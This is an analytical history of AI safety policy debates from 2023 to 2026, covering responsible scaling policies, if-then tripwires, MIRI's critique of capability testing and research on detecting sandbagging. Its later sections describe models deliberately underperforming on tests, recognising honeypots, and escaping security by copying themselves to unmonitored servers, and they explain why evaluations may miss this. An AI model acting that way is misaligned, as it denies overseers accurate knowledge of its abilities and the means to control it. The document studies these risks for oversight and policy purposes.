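Christiano estimated that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, might cut the risk by a factor of ten. Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, replied in the comments under *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that this "seems wild to me". Lifland thought the outcome depended mostly on how hard alignment turned out to be. Even perfect tests would probably buy a pause of a few years, and a few years would not help much if the problem was very hard. He guessed that a strong international treaty would lower the risk of catastrophe only from about 60 percent to 50. (He withdrew that forecast in March 2026.)

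Christiano answered that if alignment proved extremely difficult, a very good RSP would require a much longer pause. He was imagining international regulation, with export controls on countries that refused to join. The tenfold figure reflected the chance of getting clear evidence of danger before a catastrophe, assuming people then responded well. He was more worried about the response, and it seemed to him "extremely difficult to manage risks even once they appear".

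The size of the reduction depends heavily on that assumption. Let d be the share of would-be catastrophes that give clear warning in time, and r the chance that companies and governments then respond well enough to prevent disaster. The fraction of the original risk remaining is 1 − dr. If d and r are both 95 percent, about 10 percent of the risk remains, which is Christiano's tenfold reduction. If warning is just as likely but the response works only half the time, 52.5 percent remains.

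Another commenter pointed out that public policy sometimes has very large effects, citing nuclear power, medicines and workplace safety. By one count, the Netherlands' rate of fatal workplace accidents was about a seventeenth of the American rate. Lifland conceded the point but raised his own estimate only from a factor of about 1.15 to about 1.25. He and Christiano still disagreed about what a long pause would achieve. Christiano thought a world that had halted a $10 trillion industry might put a thousand times more effort into safety than a careless one, and might hold off for many years if that effort failed. Lifland doubted that even a thousandfold increase would often change the outcome. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a discussion published a few days later, one participant also thought a factor of ten was optimistic but found a factor of five "pretty doable".

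None of these figures came from data. Christiano's tenfold estimate was for something close to a worldwide system of conditional pauses, not for Anthropic's policy. He thought such a system would need less political will than an immediate moratorium, but he accepted that a great deal of danger would remain. If the original risk of extinction was 10 percent, a tenfold cut would leave 1 percent, and he thought people could reasonably object to calling that "responsible".

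One reader asked about unforeseen dangers, which no list of thresholds could include. Christiano agreed that the worry was valid but said it would not by itself persuade a government or a company to stop. He would have chosen a lower threshold than ASL-3, or stricter safeguards for any system larger than LLaMA, which Meta had released that February. He regarded the published policy as a compromise and a starting point for further argument.

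### Replication and the "science-fiction" problem

Another comment under the same post is relevant to why misuse came to lead the discussion. Christiano appears to have written it, since the writer had promoted the replication test and thought ARC might be partly responsible for the test's prominence. The comment was about a consensus paper that Russell and other experts published the same day. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), an announcement by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, summarises the paper's concerns as large-scale social harms, malicious uses and an irreversible loss of human control.

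The commenter praised the paper but was "a tiny bit nervous" about its use of autonomous replication as an example of a dangerous ability. Replication had a clear advantage as a test because it was probably easier than almost anything catastrophic, such as organising a coup or inventing superhuman weapons, so a model would probably manage it first. But it might sound improbable and a little like science fiction to the public, which might make it a poor example to list first. The commenter wrote that risks such as cyberattacks "sound much more grounded", though they are not existential in themselves either.

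The remark was about presentation, and the writer offered to defer to people who understood politics better. But it suggests that someone whose greatest fear was loss of control could choose to talk about cyberattacks first. Amodei had made a similar judgement when he told the Senate that the long-term risks were hard for lawmakers to address directly.

Christiano soon had to work within the government's priorities. On 16 April 2024, Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, named him head of AI safety at the American AI Safety Institute. His job was to design and run tests of advanced models, focusing on abilities relevant to national security, and to advise on safeguards. He gave up his position as an Anthropic trustee to take the job. In March, the news site VentureBeat had reported that some staff at NIST, the institute's parent agency, opposed appointing him because of his ties to people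 worried about extinction.

Three months after Christiano joined, his new employer released its first draft guidance, which covered only deliberate misuse. This is weak evidence that his own views had changed, because an agency's guidance reflects much more than one official's ranking of the risks. He had supported binding rules on AI companies in October, and the job gave him a chance to help build the tests that such rules might depend on.

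### Karnofsky's if-then commitment

Karnofsky explained his position three days after Christiano, in *We're not ready*. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at somewhere between 10 and 90 percent if AI that powerful came within a few years. He would have had the world pause immediately if it were up to him, but he was less certain that a partial pause would help. He thought RSPs were a good compromise with people who considered these dangers remote or expected companies to learn to handle them along the way.

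In September 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, published Karnofsky's fullest account of the idea, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a given ability, and to delay the model if those safeguards are not ready. Karnofsky chose biological and chemical weapons for his single worked example, although he worried most about misaligned AI.

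Karnofsky began with the danger Amodei had described to the Senate, that a model might supply the expertise most attackers lack. A human expert might be able to guide a beginner remotely by exchanging messages, photographs and video, and Karnofsky thought a future model might do the same.

Karnofsky then described a threshold, or "tripwire", based on an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. A model would cross it if its advice gave this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

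The ideal way to find out would be an uplift trial in which people like this actually tried to make and release a weapon. Since nobody could run such a trial, Karnofsky proposed cheaper and safer substitutes:

- Volunteers could attempt laboratory work of similar difficulty with a harmless substance, such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans.
- Volunteers could do the work with a human expert on call over a messaging service, in place of a future AI. Researchers could then turn the questions they asked into quick tests for real models.
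- Evaluators could ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. Most evaluations in 2024 were of this sort.

The experiment with a human expert could also help settle a dispute from the year before. The blogger 1a3orn had doubted that lack of knowledge was what stopped people from making bioweapons. If access to an expert did not help beginners, a model as good as the expert probably would not either.

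Passing a quiz is much easier for a model than guiding someone through an attack, so a model that fails is probably far from the tripwire, as long as the testers have tried hard to get its best performance. A model that passes may still be harmless, or may only have memorised the answers, so a quiz cannot settle whether a strong model is dangerous. Karnofsky suggested acting when a model came near the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it had crossed.

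The developer of a model over the tripwire would have to stop even a determined user from getting the dangerous advice, by training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious requests or removing the knowledge. Skilled testers would then try to get past these defences. The developer would also have to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because a thief could undo the refusal training. A developer that could not do both should not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, Karnofsky wrote, this would probably mean pausing development once a model approached the tripwire.

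### Why people who disagree about timing could agree

Karnofsky thought the arrangement would appeal both to people who expected dangerous abilities soon and to people who expected them late or never. Suppose testing costs 1 unit and the safeguards cost 100, and the developer pays for the safeguards only if a model crosses the tripwire. Someone who puts the chance of that at 1 percent expects the commitment to cost 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 2 units. Someone who puts it at 90 percent expects it to cost 91 units but also expects the safeguards to be needed, so both can sign without first agreeing on the odds. *The current state of RSPs*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2024, gives the same reason for the appeal of such policies.

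The compromise appeals less to people who disagree about something other than timing. People who think terrorists would fail even with expert advice have no reason to accept expensive safeguards once a model can give that advice. People who think a catastrophe could come without a clear warning will find the commitment too weak. Karnofsky acknowledged that no test could fully rule out a dangerous ability, and that the framework probably could not be cautious enough for some people who believed the risk was huge and imminent.

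He also acknowledged that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large profits, and that careful companies might lose to careless ones. He suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause for a company whose less careful rivals were close to overtaking it. METR had drafted one that would require the company to say openly that its scaling was no longer safe and to work with governments to restrain all companies, including itself. Such a clause makes a commitment easier to sign, but it also releases a company from that commitment when competition is most intense.

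In Karnofsky's rough timetable, more companies would publish commitments over the next year or two, followed by industry standards and outside audits. Governments could then write regulations based on whatever had worked, perhaps as early as about two years later. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already published detailed frameworks, and 16 companies had promised to have something similar by an international summit in early 2025. Karnofsky thought it was probably too soon to make any particular commitment compulsory. He and Christiano both ultimately wanted binding rules, but Christiano had written a year earlier that a competent state would regulate immediately.

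### Six thresholds

Companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. In December, Karnofsky (2024) tried to set out a method in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. A good tripwire had to be a capability connected to a plausible danger that only difficult safeguards could reduce, since a company could adopt easy ones right away. The capability also had to be one that might arrive fairly soon and that evaluators could test for.

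Finally, the possible damage had to be very large. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion, even after society had adapted. This excluded many capabilities, such as fraud. A model that was excellent at fraud might cause some early losses, but banks would improve their defences before the total grew too high.

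Karnofsky drew up a list of possible dangers after talking to company teams, the American and British AI Safety Institutes and specialists in each field. He and his collaborators made rough estimates of the damage with and without safeguards, then revised the list through several drafts. He proposed six tripwires and, for each, a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could realistically run.

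| Ability of the model | Example of a limit eval |
|---|---|
| Guide a non-expert to a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Beginners attempt harmless laboratory work of equal difficulty |
| Raise a middling state weapons programme to the level of top experts in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need the best specialists |
| Raise a middling state's hacking to the level of the leading intelligence services | Hackers attack the systems of organisations that have agreed to take part |
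| Find serious new software flaws, or ways to exploit them, dramatically faster | Security researchers use the model, and evaluators count what they find |
| Make professional persuasion far cheaper for its effect | Campaign experts try to beat the usual cost of changing a vote |
| Do the work of a leading AI research team, or otherwise greatly speed up AI progress | The model attempts real research tasks, and developers watch for faster progress |

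The test for state weapons programmes had a precedent in the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, in which an American weapons laboratory asked new physics PhDs to design a nuclear bomb without secret information.

Four of the six tripwires concern weapons or hacking. Karnofsky was least sure about hacking, because cyberattacks had caused less damage than pandemics. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread worldwide in 2017, cost an estimated $10 billion, while COVID-19 cost trillions. AI might also help defenders as much as attackers.

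Karnofsky discussed loss of control mainly under the last tripwire. A leading company had at most a few hundred top researchers in 2024. He thought a model that could replace them might be like hiring hundreds of thousands more, and the rush of new methods could produce systems with dangerous goals before anyone noticed. Developers would therefore need a plan to prevent and detect "rogue" behaviour by that point, ideally one that most alignment researchers supported. He mentioned the ability to evade human oversight only among further possibilities.

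Karnofsky's criteria partly explain this balance, since they favoured dangers that evaluators could test for and compare with past disasters. He called the list a sketch and invited people to change it. It should not be read as his ranking of the risks.

### The charge that RSPs make scaling look safe

Many people who shared Christiano's fears thought he had made a mistake. They thought a politician who heard that a company had a "responsible scaling policy" (RSP) would conclude that someone was already handling the problem. One commenter under Christiano's post called this "safety-washing". Some critics complained that supporters of RSPs were already using them to make a moratorium sound extreme. Simeon Campos, who worked on AI risk management, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies are risk management done wrong* (2023) that the framework would do harm by default, and proposed building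 on the methods that other dangerous industries used.

Christiano partly agreed about the name. He thought it useful for companies to have to defend the claim that they were acting responsibly, but worried that the word "responsible" gave a false sense of security. Another reader objected more to "scaling" because it implied that scaling would continue. Christiano said the substance mattered more than the name, which might have to be dropped.

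Critics also doubted that Anthropic's policy could ever make the company stop development. They noted that its requirements before training an ASL-3 model were largely a list of security measures, which Anthropic could complete whenever it chose and then continue. Defenders replied that Anthropic would still have to wait if a model became dangerous before the security was ready. This was a real but modest commitment. Whether the policy would ever force a long stop depended on ASL-4, which Anthropic had yet to define.

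Evan Hubinger, who had moved from MIRI to Anthropic, defended RSPs in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He welcomed campaigns for a pause but thought they lacked a coherent policy, and he saw good RSPs as a concrete first step. Barnes worried that criticism would teach companies to say as little as possible about safety, and asked critics of one company's RSP to name the companies that had none. Karnofsky disliked the idea of opposing an improvement on the grounds that people might mistake it for a solution. He added that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.

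Christiano and Karnofsky had published their real views in plain words, so these replies are a good answer to the claim that they were hiding them. The replies are less convincing on the worry about politicians, who would see the companies' policies but were unlikely to read comments on a specialist forum. To fix this, one reader suggested that every RSP and every proposal for regulation include a statement, absent from Anthropic's policy, that a well-enforced global pause would be safer if it were achievable.

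The objection is strongest where it concerns loss of control. A commenter on *ARC Evals responsible scaling policies* asked which safeguards were supposed to work against a model that only pretended to share its developers' goals. If companies kept adjusting models until they passed the tests, they might end up with models that only seemed less dangerous. Capability tests have the same problem if a model can sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability.

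In 2023 and 2024, companies argued that their models were safe because capability tests showed they were too weak to do serious harm. That argument is reasonable until a model passes the threshold, when its developer must show that the model is safe despite what it can do. A company can hire experts to attack its safeguards against misuse, but nobody had an equivalent test for misaligned goals. Christiano expected ASL-4 to require an affirmative case for safety based on "novel science". Barnes made a related point to Filan in AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), saying that the safety argument for current models relied on tests of ability, but later models might need tests of their alignment or of whether people could keep them under control.

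## MIRI's response, 2023–2024: useful tests, false assurance and the call for a halt

MIRI trusted tests less than Christiano or Karnofsky did. Its leaders wanted governments to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI, and they did not expect any set of tests to make it safe to continue. They still supported testing and asked the US government to require it, but they objected to treating a clean test result as evidence of safety.

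### Soares on the British requests

Just before the 2023 Bletchley summit, Soares reviewed the nine areas in which the British government had asked AI companies for their policies. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, he called most of the requests fine but thought some things were glaringly missing, such as independent risk assessments.

He wrote that evaluations are "at least harmless" and can be useful in the right circumstances. Red teaming would be central to the technical work if people were close to solving the alignment problem, but he believed they mostly were not. He thought both were valuable mainly because they might make it obvious sooner that a shutdown was necessary. They might also slow the race between companies somewhat.

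Soares said less about misuse. He thought it reasonable for companies to monitor how customers used their models and called this "nice to have", but he doubted it would do much to reduce existential risks. Monitoring customers would not detect a misaligned system acting on its own plan.

He judged the other requests by whether they would help governments stop AI development later. He liked labels for AI-generated material mainly because enforcing them could help governments learn who was building AI systems. He supported protecting model weights from theft, but wanted governments to add that companies could not go on publishing weights indefinitely, because he believed a published model would eventually be capable enough to guarantee human extinction. He found the request for research on AI risks "somewhat off-key" because it seemed based on the idea that companies would notice risky behaviour,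 fix it and carry on. He thought it likely that the whole modern approach to AI would not scale safely to superintelligence and that developers would need a very different one.

Soares denied that there was any responsible capability scaling. He still thought it was good for companies to write down the conditions under which they would pause, but he would have preferred a default of not scaling up unless stated conditions showed that they really needed to. He ranked Anthropic's policy first, OpenAI's a close second and Meta's last, but he would have given every company an F.

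Soares thought it useful to ask companies for policies, but much less important than five things governments could do themselves:

- set limits on the computing power that AI companies use and, more generally, on the capabilities of their models
- centralise and monitor AI chips
- halt the development of better chips indefinitely
- set up independent risk assessments
- prepare a plan for what to do "when we get to the brink"

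Soares suggested that a panel of independent actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, carry out the risk assessments. In principle, each company would pay everyone on Earth a premium for the danger it put them in. For example, using invented figures, a company with a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people, at a million dollars a life, would owe $80 trillion. No company could pay that, which fits his aim of using the assessments to help decide whether companies should be allowed to continue at all.

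The plan for the brink addressed a weakness in any policy that relies on tests. If a leading company's model fails a safety test and the company admits that it cannot proceed safely, but small research groups are not far behind, pausing only delays the danger until they catch up. Karnofsky later proposed that a company in this position ask governments to restrain everyone, but Soares wanted governments to have worked out their response beforehand.

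He left alignment research off the list because he doubted that companies or regulators could tell whether it was making progress. He recommended using an indefinite pause to invest in other routes to greater intelligence, such as enhancing human minds or running a copy of a human brain on a computer.

### Did MIRI call misuse tests a distraction?

There is little evidence that MIRI regarded misuse tests as a distraction. The word "distraction" appears once in Soares's post, in a comment by Matthew Gray that Soares included. Gray was complaining that DeepMind had paid too little attention to misuse. When the company discussed monitoring the use of AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, it described using the logs to count benefits to researchers but said nothing about checking whether anyone was designing harmful proteins. Gray thought this change of subject "seems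 like a distraction".

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, went further than Soares in support of tests. On 6 December 2023 he took part in the Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios", to which Russell also contributed. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that if anyone built smarter-than-human AI with anything like the current understanding of AI, people would lose control of it and humanity would most likely go extinct. He said existing systems posed no such threat.

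Bourgon wanted a new federal office with the power to license the most advanced AI development. He suggested that, in the meantime, Congress could require companies to test their models thoroughly for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the new AI Safety Institute. If the results revealed a national security emergency, the institute could have the power to stop development. He also proposed more public money for research on such tests, and a legal duty for developers to evaluate their models rigorously and accurately. His scheme resembles the one Amodei had put to the Senate in July, but with a stronger power to halt development.

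He had less confidence in companies' voluntary promises. He cited Anthropic's RSP as an example of a risk-reducing policy, but thought the money to be made from more capable models was a nearly insurmountable incentive to continue. He also thought that no national rule would be enough. The United States would have to lead a coalition of countries that agreed not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. The coalition would also have to use export controls to keep advanced chips from all other countries. Congress could start by creating a registry of each advanced chip's location, owner and purpose.

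After the forum, Bourgon told a reporter there was general agreement that AI already presented challenges. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* lists misinformation in the 2024 elections as one of these near-term issues and superintelligence as a long-term one.

In May 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy with the objective "Shut it Down". It wanted to persuade the major powers to end the development of frontier AI worldwide, and it feared that ordinary politics would turn any lesser law into an ineffective compromise. Until then, it asked governments and companies to build an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development quickly if they decided to.

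The strategy doesn't discuss misuse tests, but it explains why MIRI was not making its own demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. The abilities that worried MIRI most could not really be demonstrated until it was too late. MIRI still welcomed other people's efforts to demonstrate the weaker abilities that might come first.

Yudkowsky's views on misuse tests in these years are harder to establish. His best-known statement of the period was a March 2023 article in *TIME* responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause. As quoted in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he wrote that getting from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023 had taken more than sixty years, and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. He thought a short pause was inadequate and wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium, but this is not evidence that he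 considered misuse tests a distraction.

In a different argument, people concerned about bias and other existing harms often complained that talk of extinction distracted from those harms. GZERO Media's *OK doomer*, published the week after the summit, replied that the two sets of concerns were not mutually exclusive.

### MIRI's comments to NIST

In September 2024, MIRI's technical governance team sent NIST five pages of comments on AI 800-1, the draft guidance on misuse that the agency had published in July. In its summary, *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), MIRI commended the guidance as an important step and especially welcomed its advice on preventing the theft of models.

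The team noted that the draft covered only misuse and looked forward to later guidance on accidents and misalignment. It added that malicious users could make those dangers worse, for example by running powerful models without security precautions or using them to speed up unsafe AI research.

The team worried most that people would trust the tests too much. In its letter, MIRI (2024) warned that evaluations must not create "a false sense of security", because measurements of risk were so uncertain that they might not usefully inform decisions. The draft had noted that a model can look dangerous in an early test and prove harmless in later ones. The team replied that the opposite can also happen, since a model that fails to exploit one kind of software flaw may still exploit another, especially if an attacker gives it the right documentation. The team thought it might be wrong to release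 a powerful model widely at all when testers were very unsure what it could do.

The draft left each company to set its own limit on acceptable risk. MIRI wanted independent experts to set or approve these limits, and wanted the limits expressed as numbers. It gave the example of a promise not to deploy a model if doing so carried more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing more than 1,000 people. But the team conceded that nobody had a good method for telling whether a model had crossed such a limit. For the most severe risks, it wanted developers to make a positive argument for safety and have outsiders assess it. It feared that companies would otherwise get used to justifying themselves with unprincipled estimates and then do the same for misalignment, where the estimates would be even worse.

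It also asked for "red lines", firm commitments to halt development or limit deployment if a model showed certain abilities in specific tests. It recommended that companies keep the weights of powerful models private and give customers access through the company's servers, so that the company could withdraw access if a model turned out to be more capable than expected. It suggested that developers publish predictions of what new models would be able to do and record how often the predictions were right.

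### The assumptions behind a clean result

Two members of the same team, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, worked out the reasons for MIRI's caution in two papers that winter. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) begins with what developers do in practice. Testers think of ways a model could cause harm, devise safer "proxy tasks" to stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer holds it back or adds safeguards; otherwise, the developer treats it as safe.

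That last inference depends on several assumptions, and Barnett and Thiergart find most of them much easier to defend for misuse than for AI systems acting on their own.

| Assumption | When the danger is misuse | When the danger is an autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have thought of every important way to cause harm | Possible, if they can find every way an attacker could find | Much harder, since an AI may notice ways that people miss |
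| A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous one | Possible, if testers understand the threat as well as attackers do | Unclear, since an AI may succeed by a route that no human would take |
| Testers have drawn out the model's full relevant ability | Possible, if they have better access to the model than attackers | Unclear, since they must get close to the model's true limit |
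| Testers know which new dangers the next model could bring | Not yet, though perhaps later | Not feasible |

Developers also want warning before a dangerous model exists, so they look for precursors, which are weaker abilities they expect to appear first. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write code with a well-hidden back door. Barnett and Thiergart accept such cases but say nobody can yet prove that a given precursor must come first. The precursor and the dangerous ability might appear together if one underlying improvement produces both.

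Even if the precursor comes first, the next test may come too late. Anthropic's schedule is to test after every fourfold increase in computing power. That guarantees a warning only if the dangerous ability needs more than four times as much computing power as the precursor, and nobody in 2024 could measure that gap in advance.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish a list of such assumptions and justify them to outside experts. Regulators would stop development if tests showed unacceptable danger, or if the justifications were inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability.

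They present this as a practical step towards transparency. But by their own account, developers could not justify several of the assumptions about autonomous AI at the time, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly to frontier models would have had to halt development, even if the models had passed every test. An advocate of Christiano's conditional pauses could accept the same procedure and disagree only about how much justification to demand.

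### When misuse tests can work

In the second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (December 2024), Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model's success in a test conclusively sets a lower bound on its ability. A model that breaks into a practice network can break into at least that network. Safeguards must therefore be strong enough for whatever the model has already done.

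For misuse, testers' failure to get dangerous help from a model can also be informative, but only if they are better at getting it than any likely attacker. If specialists with every advantage cannot use a model to cause harm, an amateur probably cannot either. Any further abilities that no human can bring out do not matter here, because a human attacker could not use them.

Testers can get their advantage over attackers from greater access to the model. The developer can give them a version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests and let them train it further on dangerous tasks, while the public gets only a monitored version. This advantage depends on security, because if someone steals or publishes the weights, attackers have nearly the same access as the testers. Barnett and Thiergart cite expert opinion that a determined state could already steal a leading company's weights.

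They think testers can probably outperform amateurs but are less sure about states, whose abilities are secret. A state might not bother with a model that is no better than its own specialists. It would have more reason to invest in one that surpassed them or let it automate attacks on an enormous scale.

Barnett and Thiergart did not think the tests of 2024 met the condition. They considered it extremely likely that testers were overlooking important threats and failing to draw out everything the models could do. Their best example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. In a set of hacking tests called CyberSecEval 2, it exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data where a program should not allow it. When a project called Naptime gave the model better tools and a better procedure for using them, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent when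 it could try repeatedly.

A company that had set its threshold at 50 percent would have considered GPT-4 Turbo safely below it after the first set of tests and far above it after the second. The example counts against misuse tests as well as tests for misalignment, because other people found abilities that the original testers had missed, without help from a scheming AI. But it also shows that testers can correct such a mistake quickly, since Naptime's results appeared about two months after CyberSecEval 2. A developer that kept testing after release, and could still withdraw the model, would have had a chance to respond.

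### Why tests for misalignment fail

Testers of an autonomous AI have to consider what it can do on its own, which may be more than any human can get it to do. A misaligned model might use abilities that testers never found, or devise kinds of attack that they never considered. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model, also trained on genomes, that identifies a biological threat people have missed.

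Such a model might also sandbag: it might recognise that a set of hacking problems is a test and deliberately get them wrong, so that its developer installs weaker security than it needs. By 2024, some experiments suggested this was possible. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) recounts that van der Weij and colleagues had shown that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their general performance. Meinke and colleagues found that some models would underperform in contrived situations without being explicitly told to.

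Barnett and Thiergart considered one possible remedy, training the model on correct answers until it shows its real ability. They thought this might work where people already know the answers, as with known security flaws. It would not work for flaws that no human has discovered, because there would be no correct answers to train on.

Even a test that works may come too late to prevent harm from a misaligned model. If a company finds that a model would help terrorists, it can keep the model out of their hands by not releasing it, provided nobody steals it. But a misaligned model could do harm while the company is still training it or using it internally, for instance by getting around the company's security and copying itself to an unmonitored server.

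Testers could try to measure a model's goals instead of its capabilities. In a "honeypot" test, they give the model an apparent chance to misbehave unseen and watch what it does. Misbehaviour would be important evidence, but a model that behaves well may simply have recognised the trap, as Bostrom's argument about the treacherous turn suggests. Barnett and Thiergart knew of no method, even in theory, for showing that a model's goals were safe.

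Part of this argument is less damaging than it first appears, because no test puts a strict upper limit on anything. Engineers cannot prove exactly how much load a bridge will carry, so they build in a safety margin. They can rely on that margin because they have long experience of how bridges fail, and because a bridge does not behave differently during an inspection. Neither condition held for the most capable AI systems in 2024. The case against relying on capability tests is strong for a model that might understand its situation and have its own aims, but much weaker for one that is plainly incapable of either.

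Barnett and Thiergart admitted that they had no adequate alternative to tests. Their recommendations were more modest than MIRI's call for a worldwide shutdown. They wanted companies to give outside auditors the same access to models as their own staff, and to strengthen their security against both spies and the models themselves. They also wanted companies to monitor continuously for signs of misalignment and promise to halt when a model crossed a cautious red line. They expected a company in that position to face strong economic pressure to find a quick, incomplete fix, or to argue that the science of testing was too immature to justify stopping. They concluded that testing should continue but should not be the main basis for policy.

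### How much sandbagging matters

A made-up example shows how sandbagging changes the value of a clean result. Suppose a new model has a 20 percent chance of having some dangerous ability. The test detects the ability in 90 percent of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous, and the test misses 20 of them. The 800 harmless models also get clean results. So 20 of the 820 clean results, or about 2.4 percent, belong to dangerous models.

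If half the dangerous models sandbag and the test catches none of them, all 100 get clean results. The test also misses 10 of the 100 dangerous models that don't sandbag, so 110 of the 910 models with clean results are dangerous, or about 12 percent. If every dangerous model sandbagged, the figure would be 20 percent, and the developer would have learned nothing from the test.

The difference matters for a limit like the one MIRI suggested to NIST, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing more than 1,000 people. If the model has a 2.4 percent chance of being dangerous, the developer stays within the limit as long as a dangerous model would cause such a disaster less than about 4 percent of the time. If the chance is 12 percent, that threshold drops to about 0.8 percent.

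Sandbagging matters less if the only concern is misuse, because a model that consistently withholds biological information from testers will also withhold it from terrorists. Misuse tests can still give false assurance if the model distinguishes tests from real requests and helps only with real ones, or if the developer trains it to do badly on official tests.

### Can testers overcome sandbagging?

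Defenders of testing can reply that testers can train a model to do its best rather than accept its initial performance. The strongest evidence that this works came a year after Barnett and Thiergart's second paper, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a contest between two teams, run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic.

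One team prepared five models, and the other had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. The sandbagging models did badly unless the prompt contained a secret password. To count as sandbagging, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with the password than without it, which proved that its lower score understated its ability. The first team also gave harmless models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

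The investigators did no better than random guessing, which would get two or three of the five models right. In the first phase they had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified one model correctly, missed one sandbagging model and accused all three harmless ones. In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and they classified two correctly.

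Training was much better at removing the sandbagging than at identifying it. After training on a single correct answer to a question from the relevant test, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability. Some harmless models also improved, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything, but testers don't need that proof to find out what a model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training routinely for the time being.

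Suppose that, in the invented example, such training defeats sandbagging in four cases out of five. Only 20 of the 200 dangerous models then sandbag successfully, and the test misses another 18 of the remaining 180. That leaves 38 dangerous models among 838 clean results, or about 4.5 percent, which is worse than the 2.4 percent without sandbagging but much better than 12 percent.

The success has limits that fit Barnett and Thiergart's argument. Training the models on correct answers to tests they were not sandbagging did not restore their performance on the tests they were. A tester therefore needs at least one good answer to the kind of question that matters. Human experts can supply one for known pathogens and known software flaws, but nobody can supply one for an ability that no human has.

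Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons. The contest also used questions with clear right answers, and both sandbagging models in the final game came from the same original model. In another respect, the contest may have been unrealistically hard, because the first team trained its models directly to underperform. The models therefore didn't need to reason about underperforming in writing, where the investigators might have read it. Taylor and colleagues think basic monitoring would probably catch existing models that tried to sandbag.

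Other researchers have looked for ways to detect sandbagging that do not require correct answers. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) describes earlier work by Tice and colleagues, who added small random changes to the weights of underperforming models. Such changes should normally make a model worse, so an improvement suggests that they have disrupted the sandbagging. That method requires access to the weights, which outside testers often lack. The 2025 paper offers a method based on behaviour alone, derived from a mathematical model in which a perfectly rational agent would choose to sandbag.

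Another idea comes from psychologists who assess patients suspected of faking memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right by guessing. Someone who gets only 5 right almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them, since the chance of scoring that low by luck is less than one in a million. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models told to underperform. The models mostly favoured options in particular positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so their scores fell without the pattern the test detects. The follow-up study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, shuffled the options and treated the preference for certain positions as a possible sign of deliberate underperformance. It warns that a sophisticated enough model could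 imitate both the scores and the answer patterns of an honest but weaker one.

Looking inside the model may eventually help more. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* limits its most pessimistic conclusions to methods that judge a model by its behaviour. In November 2026, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* reported that attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text, work together in consistently different ways in honest and sandbagging models. It also tested ways of intervening in these networks to recover the hidden ability. But studies of sandbagging still rely mainly on models that researchers have told or trained to underperform, and a model that underperformed for its own reasons might not show the same differences.

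## Whether laws that began with misuse came to cover loss of control, 2024–2026

Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that work on nearer dangers would be practice for dealing with loss of control. If he was right, rules written mainly about weapons and hacking should have led in time to rules about AI systems that nobody can stop. By the spring of 2026, California, New York and the European Union had all adopted rules for the most advanced models, and all three sets of rules mention loss of control. But government texts had mentioned it from the beginning, and in California and New York the duties on companies became lighter as the wording about loss of control became clearer.

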